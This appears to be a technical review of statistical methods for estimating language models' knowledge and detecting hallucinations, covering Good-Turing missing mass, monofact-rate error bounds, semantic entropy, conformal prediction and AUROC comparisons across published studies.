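The result also depends on what the check accepts. The theorem figures in the table include only names that contain the word "theorem". When Li and colleagues also accepted lemmas, laws, conjectures and similar terms, the estimated total for ChatGPT-4o rose from 1,189 to 2,410. For diseases, a name passes if it is at least 90% similar to a listed one, so an invented "type 7 diabetes mellitus" would probably count. The check establishes only that a name exists, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that knowing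 a theorem's name is not the same as understanding the theorem.

Because invalid names are discarded, the estimated total doesn't reflect the error rate, so two models could have the same estimate even if one invents half the names it gives.

In another experiment, Li and colleagues used a sample of 340 biomedical questions. For each question a model answered correctly, they counted all the subject keywords attached to the question's reference documents. They estimated a total of 19,965 keywords for ChatGPT-4o, which had "shown" 12% of them. But the keywords come from the documents, so the number of unseen ones partly reflects how varied the next questions would be. I would be wary of calling the estimated total knowledge inside the model.

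### How far can the extrapolation go?

Li and colleagues tested the estimator by using a half, a third or a quarter of the responses to predict how many new theorems the rest would contain. The predictions were close, but these tests only go up to $t=3$, while the main results use $t=100$.

Theory offers little support for extrapolating that far. Orlitsky and colleagues measure the error as a share of the largest possible number of new items, $nt$, and prove that its worst-case mean square is at most about $n^{-1/t}$. Always guessing $nt/2$ gives a worst-case mean square of 1/4. With $n=600{,}000$ names and $t=100$, the bound is 0.88 (taking its unstated constant as 1), which is worse than guessing. It drops below 1/4 only when $t$ is under about 10. Orlitsky and colleagues also prove that no method can predict reliably when $t$ grows beyond a constant multiple of $\log n$. According to *Dualizing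 Le Cam's method for functional estimation* (2019), the best achievable squared error shrinks roughly as $n^{-2/(t+1)}$, apart from logarithmic factors. This rate is fast for $t=2$ but extremely slow for $t=100$.

These are worst cases over all distributions, and the errors for real models may be much smaller. In the held-out test at $t=3$, where the sample is a quarter of the responses (at most 150,000 names), the bound of Orlitsky and colleagues would allow an error of about 62,000 theorems, but the actual errors were far smaller. The held-out tests are therefore better evidence, but they don't cover the range that matters.

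Li and colleagues chose $t=100$ because the estimates level off at around $t=80$. But the formula levels off for any model once $k$ is fixed. With $k=6$, each singleton adds 5.7 items at $t=80$, 5.8 at $t=100$ and never more than 6. A model that could keep naming new items forever would show the same plateau.

Some of the published totals are also inconsistent. For Mistral-7B, the estimated total is 1,723 for diseases of particular body parts but only 1,276 for all diseases. For DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini-1.5-flash, the estimated total for theorems exceeds the total for mathematical concepts, which include theorems. The ranking of models with similar totals therefore deserves little weight.

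### Facts that appear once in the training data

The second use of these statistics, in Kalai and Vempala's (2024) *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, treats the training documents as the sample, drawn from a distribution over facts. The missing mass is then the probability that one more document would state a fact that the training data lacks. Its Good-Turing estimate is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by the number of documents $n$. Kalai and Vempala call this estimate the monofact rate, and Kalai and colleagues call a closely related quantity the singleton rate.

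Their theorem holds with probability at least $1-\gamma$:

$$\text{error rate}\ \ge\ \frac{f_1}{n}-\text{miscalibration}-\frac{3e^{-s}}{\gamma}-\sqrt{\frac{6\ln(6/\gamma)}{n}}$$

The error rate is the probability that the model generates a false statement. The number $s$ describes how rare true statements are, with at most $e^{-s}$ of them for every false one. Miscalibration compares the model with the distribution behind the training data. If we group statements by the probability the model gives them, a calibrated model's probability for each group matches the group's average probability under that distribution.

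The total probability that a calibrated model gives to unseen statements must roughly match the total that the training distribution gives them, which is called the missing mass. But nothing in the data distinguishes the true unseen statements from the false ones, and there are far more false ones, so nearly all of that probability goes to false statements.

Kalai and colleagues extended the theorem to questions and to the answer "I don't know". Let $N$ be the number of training examples, $\mathrm{sr}$ the share of them that are the only answered example for their question, and $E$ the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question. With probability at least 99%,

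$$\text{error rate}\ \ge\ \mathrm{sr}-\frac{2}{E}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\text{miscalibration}$$

Birthdays are a good example because each person has 364 possible wrong dates. Suppose the training data contains ten million birthday statements, and two million people's birthdays appear exactly once, so the singleton rate is 0.2. The second term is 0.005 and the third is 0.042, so a calibrated model gets at least 15.3% of birthday questions wrong. With a billion statements and the same singleton rate, the minimum rises to 18.9%. With only 100,000 statements, the third term alone is 0.33, so the bound is negative and gives no minimum error rate.

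The bound can't be much higher, because Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated model that nearly attains it. It memorises every birthday in the data and guesses uniformly for everyone else. With ten million statements, its error rate is at most 20.4%. This model gets all two million singletons right. It errs only on people who never appear in the data, and the number of singletons only indicates how common such people are.

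### What the theorem assumes

Both versions assume that the training data contains no false statements and that its examples are drawn independently. Kalai and Vempala also assume at most one fact per document. Their most important assumption, which they call regularity, is that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Kalai and colleagues instead assume that each correct answer is random and unrelated to the others.

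This suits birthdays but not arithmetic, where a model can learn a rule and apply it to new cases. The theorem also doesn't explain invented references to books and articles. Most real publications appear many times in the data, so Kalai and Vempala look for other causes of these errors, such as limited model capacity.

Errors in the training data would probably raise the model's error rate. But Kalai and Vempala concede that some departures from their assumptions, such as documents that contain several facts, might lower it.

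### The role of abstention

A model makes no errors if it always answers "I don't know", or if it looks up a fixed set of questions in a database and abstains on all others. These models don't violate the theorem, because they are badly miscalibrated. A calibrated model abstains about as often as its training text does, and most text either states a birthday or doesn't mention it.

For this reason Kalai and colleagues say that such errors are inevitable only for base models, which have been trained only to predict text. Later training can teach a model to abstain, though common tests discourage it. Of the ten benchmarks they examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know", so guessing can only raise the score. They propose stating a confidence target in the question and penalising wrong answers accordingly. With a target of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points and a right one gains one.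 A model that is 80% sure would then expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point from answering, and should abstain. *Nature* published a version of this work as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

### Why the singleton rate can't score an answer

The singleton rate describes a whole type of fact in a body of training data. It is the same 0.2 for Einstein's birthday, which appears many times, as for the birthday of someone the data never mentions. Most users can't compute the rate because they don't have the training data.

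The singleton rate is also unrelated to the missing mass of a model's answers to one question. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and got 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong. The Good-Turing estimate for these answers is 3/3 = 1. If the model had answered 3 July all three times, the estimate would have been 0, but the singleton rate for birthdays would have been the same.

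### Tests and objections

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by controlling how often facts repeat. They trained simple models on 10,000 film records. These models choose each item based only on the previous one. As the monofact rate rose from 0 to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose from about 0 to about 50%. The gap between the two rates when every fact is a monofact fits the theorem only if miscalibration is also large there, and they found that miscalibration rose with the monofact rate.

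Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned small versions of the older language models T5 and GPT-2 on invented biographies. Repeating 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training cut T5-Small's false statements by roughly 40%, without changing the monofact rate of the original data. The repetition made the model overconfident about some facts, so it generated unfamiliar ones less often. Late repetition increased GPT-2's false statements, while early repetition reduced them by 8–10%. The strength of the relationship varied so much between models that they advise against using the bound to predict an exact error rate.

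Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, argue that the problem stems from how often a model innovates, meaning that it produces statements outside its training data, rather than from calibration. If the training data is all true, every false statement is an innovation. Conversely, under the regularity assumption, a model that innovates will almost certainly produce some falsehoods. Giving up calibration therefore helps only if the model also stops innovating.

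They also note that one version of the original bound weakens as the training data grows, which might suggest that enough data would solve the problem. Kalai and Vempala avoid this implication by also assuming that all unseen statements have the same expected probability. Das and Srivastava reach a similar conclusion without that assumption. But they note that the framework doesn't define truth independently of the data source. For a model trained on a sample of Wikipedia, a "fact" is anything that might appear in Wikipedia, and everything else counts as a hallucination.

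That definition fits scientific discoveries poorly, because they are both true and new. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) show that the original assumptions give discoveries almost no probability. They replace regularity with a "frontier" of plausible candidates, each with a probability between $\alpha$ and $\beta$ of being true. If the monofact rate is 0.2 and $\beta$ is 0.3, discoveries can make up at most about 6% of a calibrated model's output, ignoring sampling error.

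The monofact rate thus limits discoveries as well as predicting errors. Uzunoglu and colleagues trained models on chemical formulas and DNA sequences, and the models trained on more monofacts recovered more correct results from after their knowledge cutoffs. If every frontier candidate has an even chance of being true, the model should produce one false candidate for each discovery, and the monofact rate can't be used to tell them apart.

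## What can be known without reference answers?

Suppose someone asks a model ten times for the capital of Australia, and it answers "Sydney" every time. All ten answers are wrong, because the capital is Canberra. Yet the semantic entropy is 0 because the sample has only one meaning class, and the Good-Turing estimate of the missing mass is 0 because the sample has no singletons.

If Australia moved its capital to Sydney and nobody retrained the model, it would give the same ten answers with the same token probabilities. Every reference-free score would stay the same, even though the answer would have changed from wrong to right.

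### Two worlds with the same model

A reference-free score depends only on the question and what the model produces for it. If two worlds contain the same model but have different correct answers, the score is the same in both, so we can't use it to tell which world is real.

This also applies to a whole set of questions. The model's most common answer to every question could be right in one world, while in another the right answer to every question is one that the model never gives. Every score is the same in both worlds, but the error rate of the most common answers is 0% in the first and 100% in the second. An upper limit on the error rate calculated from only the scores has to hold in both worlds, so it can't be lower than 100%.

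A lower limit requires an assumption that rules out the second world. Noorani and colleagues assume in their theory that the model gives each answer exactly as often as that answer is correct, which is a very strong assumption. Users of semantic entropy usually rely on the weaker assumption that wrong answers vary more than right ones. This is often true, but finding out when requires reference answers.

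Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026), in *From Seeing to Reporting*, prove a formal version for models that list the objects in an image. Consider any rule that accepts or rejects a list based only on the model's output. Let $P_0$ be the distribution of outputs in a world where the list is accurate enough, and $P_1$ the distribution in a world where it is not. Then

$$P_1(\text{accept})\ \ge\ P_0(\text{accept})-\mathrm{TV}(P_0,P_1)$$

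TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. If it is 0, the rule accepts bad lists as often as good ones. The formula also covers worlds that differ slightly. Suppose the second world contains one extra object, which the model reports at most 1% of the time and which doesn't affect the rest of its output. The distance over ten calls is then at most 0.1, so a rule that accepts 95% of the good lists must accept at least 85% of the bad ones.

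The same proof shows that outputs alone can't establish which of two lists is more accurate. Choosing between uncertainty scores raises a similar problem, because the scores often disagree. In *Position*, Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5-32B on a set of science questions and compared the 10% that each score rated most uncertain. Their similarity figures imply that the lists for semantic entropy and $U_{\text{EigV}}$ shared about 24% of their questions, and those for semantic entropy and P(True) about 15%. Two random lists would share 10%. Determining which list contains more errors requires reference answers.

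### What contradictions prove

If a question has exactly one correct answer, two conflicting answers can't both be right, so disagreement proves that some answers are wrong even without a reference. In the ten-answer sample with counts 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1, at most four answers are correct, so at least 60% are wrong. All ten could be wrong, because the correct answer may not be in the sample. The ten "Sydney" answers could all be right or all be wrong, so perfect consistency doesn't show whether a sample is correct.

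Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use contradictions to find errors that two models share. They pair each statement with its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" with "61 is greater than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them.

In their worked example, two models both accept the false statement in 10 of 100 pairs. In six of those pairs they also accept the true statement, which proves a shared error. In the other four they reject the true statement, which looks exactly like a correct verdict. Gorbett and colleagues prove that 6% is the best lower limit possible without labels. The best upper limit is the share of pairs in which both models accept the same statement, which is 100% if they judge the other 90 pairs correctly.

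They also tested 15 models with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, contradictions exposed between 30% and 78% of the false statements that both models accepted. Training a model to be more consistent could lower this share without making the model more accurate.

### Confident error

How much the Sydney problem matters depends on how often models repeat a mistake. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call an error self-consistent if the greedy answer is wrong and 15 sampled answers all have the same meaning as it. They compared Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer errors of other kinds, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly.

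Semantic entropy had an AUROC of only 0.36 to 0.54 on these errors. This is partly because the category is defined to contain only errors with no variation in meaning. The AUROC can fall below 0.5 because some correct answers vary in meaning, which makes them look less certain than the errors.

Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, found the same problem in GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They took questions from finance exams and a set of financial calculations, then changed them in ten ways, such as paraphrasing them, translating them or reordering the options. They measured how well the answers to the different versions agreed, on a scale from 0 to 1. (The same question can appear several times in the counts below, once for each kind of change.)

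| Agreement | Correct | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or higher | 19,579 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
| Below 0.8 | 1,577 | 801 | 33.7% |

Errors are almost six times as common when agreement is low. But most answers have high agreement, so they still account for 60% of the errors. Discarding the low-agreement answers would reduce the error rate only from 8.7% to 5.8%. In 78% of the high-agreement errors, the model gave the same wrong answer to every version.

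Reasoning seems to make a model more likely to repeat the same mistake across samples. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off, keeping the weights the same. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the 32-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the probability of a match rose from 0.30 to 0.49. Reasoning also made errors much rarer, so a user may still see fewer confident errors. However, disagreement between samples is less likely to expose the errors that remain.

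Other signals in the model can help identify some confident errors. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examines answers to which models gave a probability of at least 0.95. Agreement between samples separated right answers from wrong ones barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.54 for Mistral-7B and 0.52 for Qwen-8B. The entropy of the models' final token probabilities did better, with AUROCs of 0.69 and 0.73 respectively. The two-worlds argument doesn't rule out such correlations, but it implies that measuring them requires reference answers.

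A second model can also help, although it may share the first model's misconceptions. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Zhang and colleagues' results are less encouraging, since their two models were both consistently wrong on 159 of 4,264 shared items, when about 45 would be expected if the models erred independently.

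Picking models from different developers may not solve this. Gorbett and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read each model's verdict on whether a statement is true from its internal state. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models judged true fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, that share rose slightly.

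### What calibration changes

Reference answers to other questions can be used to measure how often unanimous answers are wrong. If 6% of the unanimous answers in a large calibration set are wrong, a new unanimous answer to the same kind of question has about a 6% chance of being wrong. No reference-free score could establish that probability by itself.

But "Sydney" for the capital of Australia gets the same 6% as a unanimous "Paris" for the capital of France. Split conformal prediction with a 90% target might well return a single-answer set for each question. The guarantee allows a tenth of the sets to miss the correct answer, and the Australian set would be one of them.

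Chen and colleagues argue that conformal prediction exposes confident errors because it has to enlarge the answer sets until they include the truth. This holds on average but not for every question. As with the everything-else label in CPQ, confident errors in the calibration set can enlarge the sets for questions the model answers correctly, while the set for Australia's capital may still lack Canberra.

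The two-worlds argument still applies to the new question, because changing its correct answer affects neither the model's output nor the calibration data. Calibration replaces an assumption about how the model relates to the truth with one about how new questions relate to the calibration questions, which is easier to satisfy. For example, a hospital could pick calibration questions at random from those its doctors ask, but it can't make a model's answer probabilities match the truth.

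### Varied answers that are all acceptable

High uncertainty can be just as misleading. *Variability Need Not Imply Error* (Ilia and Aziz, 2024) uses the question "What is a date?" One model might describe a fruit, a day in the calendar and a romantic meeting, all of which are right. Another might give three different nonsensical answers. Both would have the same semantic entropy, and a third model that repeated one nonsensical answer would look more certain than either.

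Questions like this also undermine the proof by contradiction. If several answers can be right, the counts 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1 no longer show that 60% of the answers are wrong, because all ten might be correct.

Ilia and Aziz propose estimating the probability that the model gives an adequate answer, which they call PROBAR. A judge, usually another language model, looks at each of the $n$ sampled answers $s_i$ separately:

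$$\mathrm{PROBAR}(x)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[s_i\text{ is adequate}]$$

The first model in the date example would score 1, and the other two would score 0. In tests with models from the older OPT family, PROBAR predicted errors better than semantic entropy in nearly every setting, including on unambiguous questions.

For 50 ambiguous questions, Ilia and Aziz also computed semantic entropy from meaning classes that people had assigned. PROBAR with an automatic judge still did better, so more accurate grouping would not have closed the gap. The main problem was probably the assumption behind semantic entropy that varied meanings indicate an error.

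The judge is not given a reference answer, so PROBAR is technically reference-free. But the judge uses information from outside the model being scored, either its own knowledge or a passage that contains the answer. If the judge also wrongly treats Sydney as Australia's capital, ten "Sydney" answers get a perfect score. In these tests the judge was Mistral-Nemo, a much newer model than OPT, so some of PROBAR's advantage may come from the judge's greater knowledge.

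### A guarantee about the next response

Pang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Conformal Inference*, derive a conformal guarantee without using any correct answers. They represent each response as a vector $v_i$ of length 1, with similar texts pointing in similar directions. The score measures how unusual a response is among $n$ responses:

$$\Phi_i=1-\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{n}(v_i\cdot v_j)^2}$$

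It is 0 if all the vectors point the same way and $1-1/\sqrt n$ if response $i$ is at right angles to all the others. The method takes a high quantile of the scores as its threshold, and the set contains every text that scores no higher. If the responses are exchangeable, then

$$P(Y_{n+1}\in C_n)\ge1-\alpha$$

This looks like the guarantee of split conformal prediction, but $Y_{n+1}$ is the model's next response, not the correct answer.

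Suppose nine responses name Sydney and have identical vectors, and a tenth text names Canberra and has a similarity of 0.5 to each of them. The Canberra text scores 0.43, and each Sydney response scores about 0.04. Any threshold between these values excludes the correct answer, yet the set will cover nearly all of the model's future responses.

The guarantee still helps describe the model. The set can include texts the model has not yet produced, and at most a share $\alpha$ of future responses should fall outside it. Like the missing mass, the guarantee concerns the chance that the model will produce an answer unlike its earlier ones.

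In practice, coverage sometimes fell below the target. On NQ-Open, a set of questions from web searches, it was 89% instead of 95%. Pang and colleagues attribute this to small pools of nearly identical responses, which produce many tied scores. Ties alone should not have this effect, since they can only raise coverage in ordinary conformal prediction. The pools also contained deliberate outliers and answers steered towards a standard form, so the coverage figures apply to this mixture and not to the model's own answer distribution.

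A second part of the method, conformal alignment, filters out unusual responses. It does use reference answers, to calibrate how strict the filter should be. For each calibration question, it finds the lowest strictness at which the worst responses kept are closer, by a chosen margin, to the reference answers than the worst ones discarded. Pang and colleagues call the resulting filter label-free because it needs no reference answers for new questions, though calibration requires them.

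Its guarantee compares the kept responses with the discarded ones, so all the kept responses may still be wrong. The proof also assumes that making the filter stricter never turns a success into a failure, which isn't always true because a stricter filter can start to discard good responses.

### Removing information on purpose

Another way to test an uncertainty score is to make a question harder and see whether the score rises. *LLMs as Implicit Imputers* (van Buuren, 2026) takes this idea from multiple imputation, a statistical method that fills in missing data several times. The filled-in values should differ more when more information is missing.

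van Buuren took 400 passages from SQuAD, with one question each, and gave GPT-4o-mini all of a passage, the first 50%, 30% or 10% of it, or none. The model answered ten times at each level. The entropy of its answers rose steadily as the passage got shorter. To measure how much a passage $C$ helps, van Buuren compares its entropy $H(C)$ with the entropy $H_0$ without any passage:

$$\rho_R(C)=\frac{\max(0,\,H_0-H(C))}{H_0}$$

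The full passage removed about 80% of the entropy. The share of the most common answer, a simpler measure of confidence, responded much less. In a subset of 148 questions that depended strongly on the passage, accuracy fell to 0.05 without it, but the most common answer still had an average share of 0.52. (van Buuren selected this subset partly by entropy, so it flatters entropy somewhat.)

Comparing the entropies with and without a passage requires no reference answers. This test can reveal that a score ignores missing information, but passing it doesn't show that the score measures correctness. Even a passage with a false statement could remove all the entropy by leading the model to repeat the same wrong answer. A rise in entropy when information is added doesn't always indicate a fault either. Even for an ideal reasoner, new information reduces entropy only on average, because a surprising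 fact can make the answer less certain.

For 41 of the 400 questions, about 10%, the model was always right with the full passage and consistently wrong without it, with an entropy of about 0. One of these questions was what "AFC" stands for. With a passage about the Super Bowl, the model answered "American Football Conference". Without it, the answers shown were all "Asian Football Confederation", except for one "Asian Football Conference". Van Buuren counts this as a biased error, but the Asian Football Confederation is a real organisation and a sensible answer without the passage. The example therefore involves acceptable variety as well as confident error, and some of the other 40 may too.

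### What reference answers cost

The first difficulty is the amount of labelling required. If someone checks a random sample of a model's answers and finds no errors, the sample must contain at least 59 answers to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5%, and at least 299 to show that it is below 1%. If the claim covers only unanimous answers, all of the checked answers must be unanimous.

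Fewer labels may be enough for a simpler decision. Shi and colleagues chose whether to delete objects that a second report did not confirm. With five labelled images, the average loss from choosing wrongly fell from 0.43 to 0.17 errors per image. They also note that picking the best of $N$ scoring models, to within $\varepsilon$ in error rate, takes a number of labels proportional to $\log(N/\beta)/\varepsilon^2$, where $\beta$ is the acceptable chance of failure. Testing more scoring models therefore requires few extra labels, but halving $\varepsilon$ quadruples the number needed.

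The labelled examples also have to include false statements. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that a detector trained only on correct statements typically can't learn to recognise false ones, but that adding labelled false statements makes the task possible in principle. A reference answer can supply these false examples, because a model's answers can be marked wrong when they conflict with it. The paper leaves open whether the result holds when some labels are wrong.

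Some questions have too many correct answers to list easily. The POTATO questions of McCabe and colleagues, for example, have as many as 722 correct categories. Any correct answer missing from the list counts as an error. Chen and colleagues suggest splitting long answers into claims, such as the dose of a drug, because a claim can be true or false even when the whole answer could take many forms.

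Grading introduces its own errors. If the true error rate is $e$, and the grader accepts a share $a$ of wrong answers and rejects a share $b$ of right ones, the measured error rate is

$$m=e(1-a)+(1-e)b$$

A system with a true error rate of 14% would appear to meet a 10% limit if the grader accepted 30% of its wrong answers and made no other mistakes, since $m$ would be 9.8%. The true error rate is $e = (m-b)/(1-a-b)$, which can be estimated once people have checked enough of the grader's verdicts to estimate $a$ and $b$. Lenient graders are a risk in practice. Chen and colleagues point out that Kuhn and colleagues counted an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L overlap with the reference answer exceeded 0.3. By that standard, the wrong sotorasib answer, KRAS G12D, would pass if the model wrote it as a full sentence.

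Finally, the new questions may differ from the calibration questions. Suppose a model gets 2% of ordinary questions wrong and 50% of those that involve a common misconception. If misconception questions make up 10% of the calibration set, the model's error rate on that set is 6.8%. If they make up 30% of the new questions, the same model's error rate is 16.4%.

Detectors trained on labels have the same problem. Gorbett and colleagues trained one to find false statements that two models both accept. Its AUROC was 0.82 on new statements from the datasets it was trained on, but only 0.64 to 0.66 on other datasets.

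If only the mix of questions has changed, and the new mix is known, weighting the calibration questions to match it can correct the error rate. But if the correct answers have changed, as when a country moves its capital, the model's output doesn't reveal the change. Zhang and colleagues recommend labelling a small sample in each new field before relying on agreement there, and it would be worth repeating this check as the facts change.

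## Which scores detect wrong answers best in tests?

No score detects wrong answers best in every test. The top scores usually beat ordinary semantic entropy by a few hundredths of AUROC, and the order of several of them changes from one study to the next. Better statistics help most when only one or two answers are available, and much of that advantage disappears with five or ten.

### The usual test

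In the usual test, the score comes from several answers sampled at temperature 1, but the judge marks a separate answer generated at a low temperature. In the ten-answer sample with counts 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1, the low-temperature answer will probably be A, the most common answer. If A is correct, the question counts as right, and a high uncertainty score counts against the method even though six of the ten sampled answers were wrong.

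If the scores of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flags 20% of the right answers catches about 60% of the wrong ones at an AUROC of 0.78 and about 64% at 0.80. Real scores are less smoothly distributed, so this example shows only roughly the effect of a 0.02 gain in AUROC.

Some studies also measure how accurate a model becomes as it withholds more of its most uncertain answers. This is closer to what a user cares about, but it depends heavily on the model's accuracy before it withholds anything, so AUROC is better for comparing scores across datasets. When Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues tested evidential semantic entropy on Llama-2-7B, its AUROC was 0.77 on SQuAD and 0.83 on TriviaQA, while the area under the accuracy curve was 0.34 and 0.80.

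### One to five answers

With a single sampled answer, semantic entropy is always 0, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5. Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues tested another score, the probability of unseen strings, with Falcon-40B on 500 TriviaQA questions, using Llama-3-8B as the judge. One prompt asked for very brief answers and another asked for a full sentence. The score did about as well as predictive entropy, and it did as well with one answer as with several.

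That stability is not very surprising, because with one answer $s$ the missing mass is $1-p(s\mid x)$, which ranks questions in the same order as $-\log p(s\mid x)$. The result shows that a string's own probability helps detect errors, but not that missing mass adds anything to it.

The later test of evidential semantic entropy was much broader. Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues ran 40 experiments, testing ten models on each of four datasets. The models came from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families and had 7 to 40 billion parameters. Half were base models, and half were versions tuned to follow instructions. Each experiment used 500 questions and five sampled answers per question, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The table averages the published AUROCs.

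| Score | Base models | Instruction-tuned models | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential semantic entropy | 0.802 | 0.784 | 0.793 |
| Kernel language entropy | 0.786 | 0.776 | 0.781 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.782 | 0.767 | 0.775 |
| Discrete semantic entropy | 0.772 | 0.763 | 0.768 |
| Unseen-string probability | 0.780 | 0.731 | 0.756 |
| Predictive entropy | 0.756 | 0.745 | 0.750 |
| P(True) | 0.679 | 0.696 | 0.687 |
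| Classifier trained on reference answers | 0.673 | 0.682 | 0.678 |

Evidential semantic entropy beat semantic entropy in 37 of the 40 experiments, but its average lead was only 0.018. Among instruction-tuned models, its lead over kernel language entropy was not statistically significant. The significance test also treats the 40 experiments as independent, which can overstate significance because they share questions and model families.

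The unseen-string probability detects wrong answers almost as well as semantic entropy on base models, but worse than even predictive entropy on instruction-tuned ones. This is likely because tuning changes a model's token probabilities so that they no longer reflect how often it is right. Results on tuned models matter more in practice because most chatbots are tuned.

The trained classifier had the lowest average AUROC, but the highest on SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems, for three of the ten models. Reference answers can help a lot when the questions are all of one kind. P(True) was even less predictable, with an AUROC ranging from 0.43, worse than chance, to 0.84.

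Ciosek and colleagues tested their Bayesian estimator on Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.2-3B and the 24-billion-parameter Mistral Small, using the same four datasets. With two answers per question, its AUROC averaged 0.749 across the twelve pairs of model and dataset, compared with 0.677 for discrete semantic entropy. With five answers, the averages were much closer, at 0.781 and 0.765. The estimator was often competitive even with only one answer per question, again because it uses the string's probability.

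Their main result is that the method needs only 59% as many answers as the estimators of Farquhar and colleagues to reach the same AUROC. That figure excludes the 20,000 answers (100 to each of 200 questions) used to learn how many meanings to expect for each combination of model and dataset. If the method replaces ten answers with about six, it has to handle nearly 5,000 questions to save that many answers.

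### Ten answers and the class counts

McCabe and colleagues compared scores on five models with 3.8 to 12 billion parameters and four datasets, with ten answers per question. The datasets ranged from 131 questions to more than 7,000. To get one ranking from the 20 combinations, they used the Bradley–Terry model, which chess federations use in similar forms to rate players. Each score $i$ gets a strength $s_i$, such that

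$$P(i\text{ beats }j)=\frac{s_i}{s_i+s_j}$$

For each combination, they simulated 100 matches between each pair of scores. Each match drew both AUROCs from their ranges of statistical uncertainty, so two scores with nearly equal AUROCs each won about half the time. The fractional class count $U_{\text{EigV}}$ and kernel language entropy tied for first, each with a plausible rank between first and third. The hybrid class count had a plausible rank between first and fourth, and semantic nearest-neighbour entropy was sixth. So a simple estimate of how many different things the model might say did as well as the more elaborate kernel language entropy. These ranks reflect how often one score beats another, but not by how much.

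McCabe and Huang ran a similar comparison with five models of up to 32 billion parameters and six datasets of up to 1,000 questions each. They removed the accompanying passages to make the questions harder. $U_{\text{EigV}}$ came first again, followed by the hybrid entropy and a version of SENECA that uses $U_{\text{EigV}}$ to estimate the number of classes. Kernel language entropy, which had shared first place in the earlier study, ranked below all three.

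Five corrected entropies lower down the list, including Chao-Shen and the standard version of SENECA, had average AUROCs within 0.00055 of one another. In a test with 300 wrong and 700 right answers, that difference would be about 115 of the 210,000 pairs of one wrong and one right answer. All five scored higher than both ordinary forms of semantic entropy, so correcting the estimate helped a little, but it hardly mattered which of the five corrections was used.

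Pan and colleagues tested SHADE with four models of 3.8 to 8 billion parameters and reported results on four datasets. The table gives the average AUROC for different numbers of answers.

| Score | 5 answers | 8 answers | 10 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHADE | 0.694 | 0.709 | 0.694 |
| Hybrid entropy | 0.693 | 0.708 | 0.693 |
| Number of classes | 0.677 | 0.706 | 0.701 |
| Plug-in entropy | 0.671 | 0.703 | 0.705 |
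| Kernel language entropy | 0.654 | 0.660 | 0.671 |
| "Discrete semantic entropy" | 0.639 | 0.616 | 0.649 |

SHADE is best with five answers, by 0.001, but behind plug-in entropy with ten. However, the table's fourth and last rows should be identical, because the paper defines discrete semantic entropy as the plug-in entropy of the meaning classes. They differ by between 0.03 and 0.09. Perhaps the two rows come from different groupings or different samples, but the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. Until someone does, we can't conclude much from the smaller differences in the table.

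### Why better estimates of entropy change so little

The corrections don't improve detection, even though they can substantially reduce the error in an entropy estimate. The main reason is that AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, which the corrections mostly preserve.

This is easy to see with five answers, because they can split into classes in only seven ways. The Chao-Shen value in the last row of the table uses the software fix that counts one fewer singleton.

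| Counts | Number of classes | Plug-in entropy | Chao-Shen entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4, 1 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| 3, 2 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| 3, 1, 1 | 3 | 0.95 | 1.49 |
| 2, 2, 1 | 3 | 1.05 | 1.36 |
| 2, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 1.33 | 2.28 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 5 | 1.61 | 3.49 |

The correction more than doubles the last value but changes the order in only two places. It puts 4, 1 above 3, 2 and puts 3, 1, 1 above 2, 2, 1. A class count treats the patterns in each of these pairs as ties because they have the same number of classes. All three scores order every other pair of patterns the same way, so their AUROCs can differ only through pairs of questions whose patterns form one of those two pairs.

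Ten answers allow 42 patterns, so the scores can disagree more, but the published results also show that a more accurate estimate is not necessarily better at detecting errors. In McCabe and Huang's simulations with equally likely classes and fewer draws than classes, the James-Stein estimator, which pulls the observed shares towards equality, had a typical error of 1.35 nats, compared with 0.49 for SENECA. Yet both belong to the group of five whose AUROCs were almost the same. In the SHADE experiments with ten answers, SHADE's estimate of the number of classes was off by 3.01 on average and a simple count of the observed classes by 3.65, but the count detected errors slightly better.

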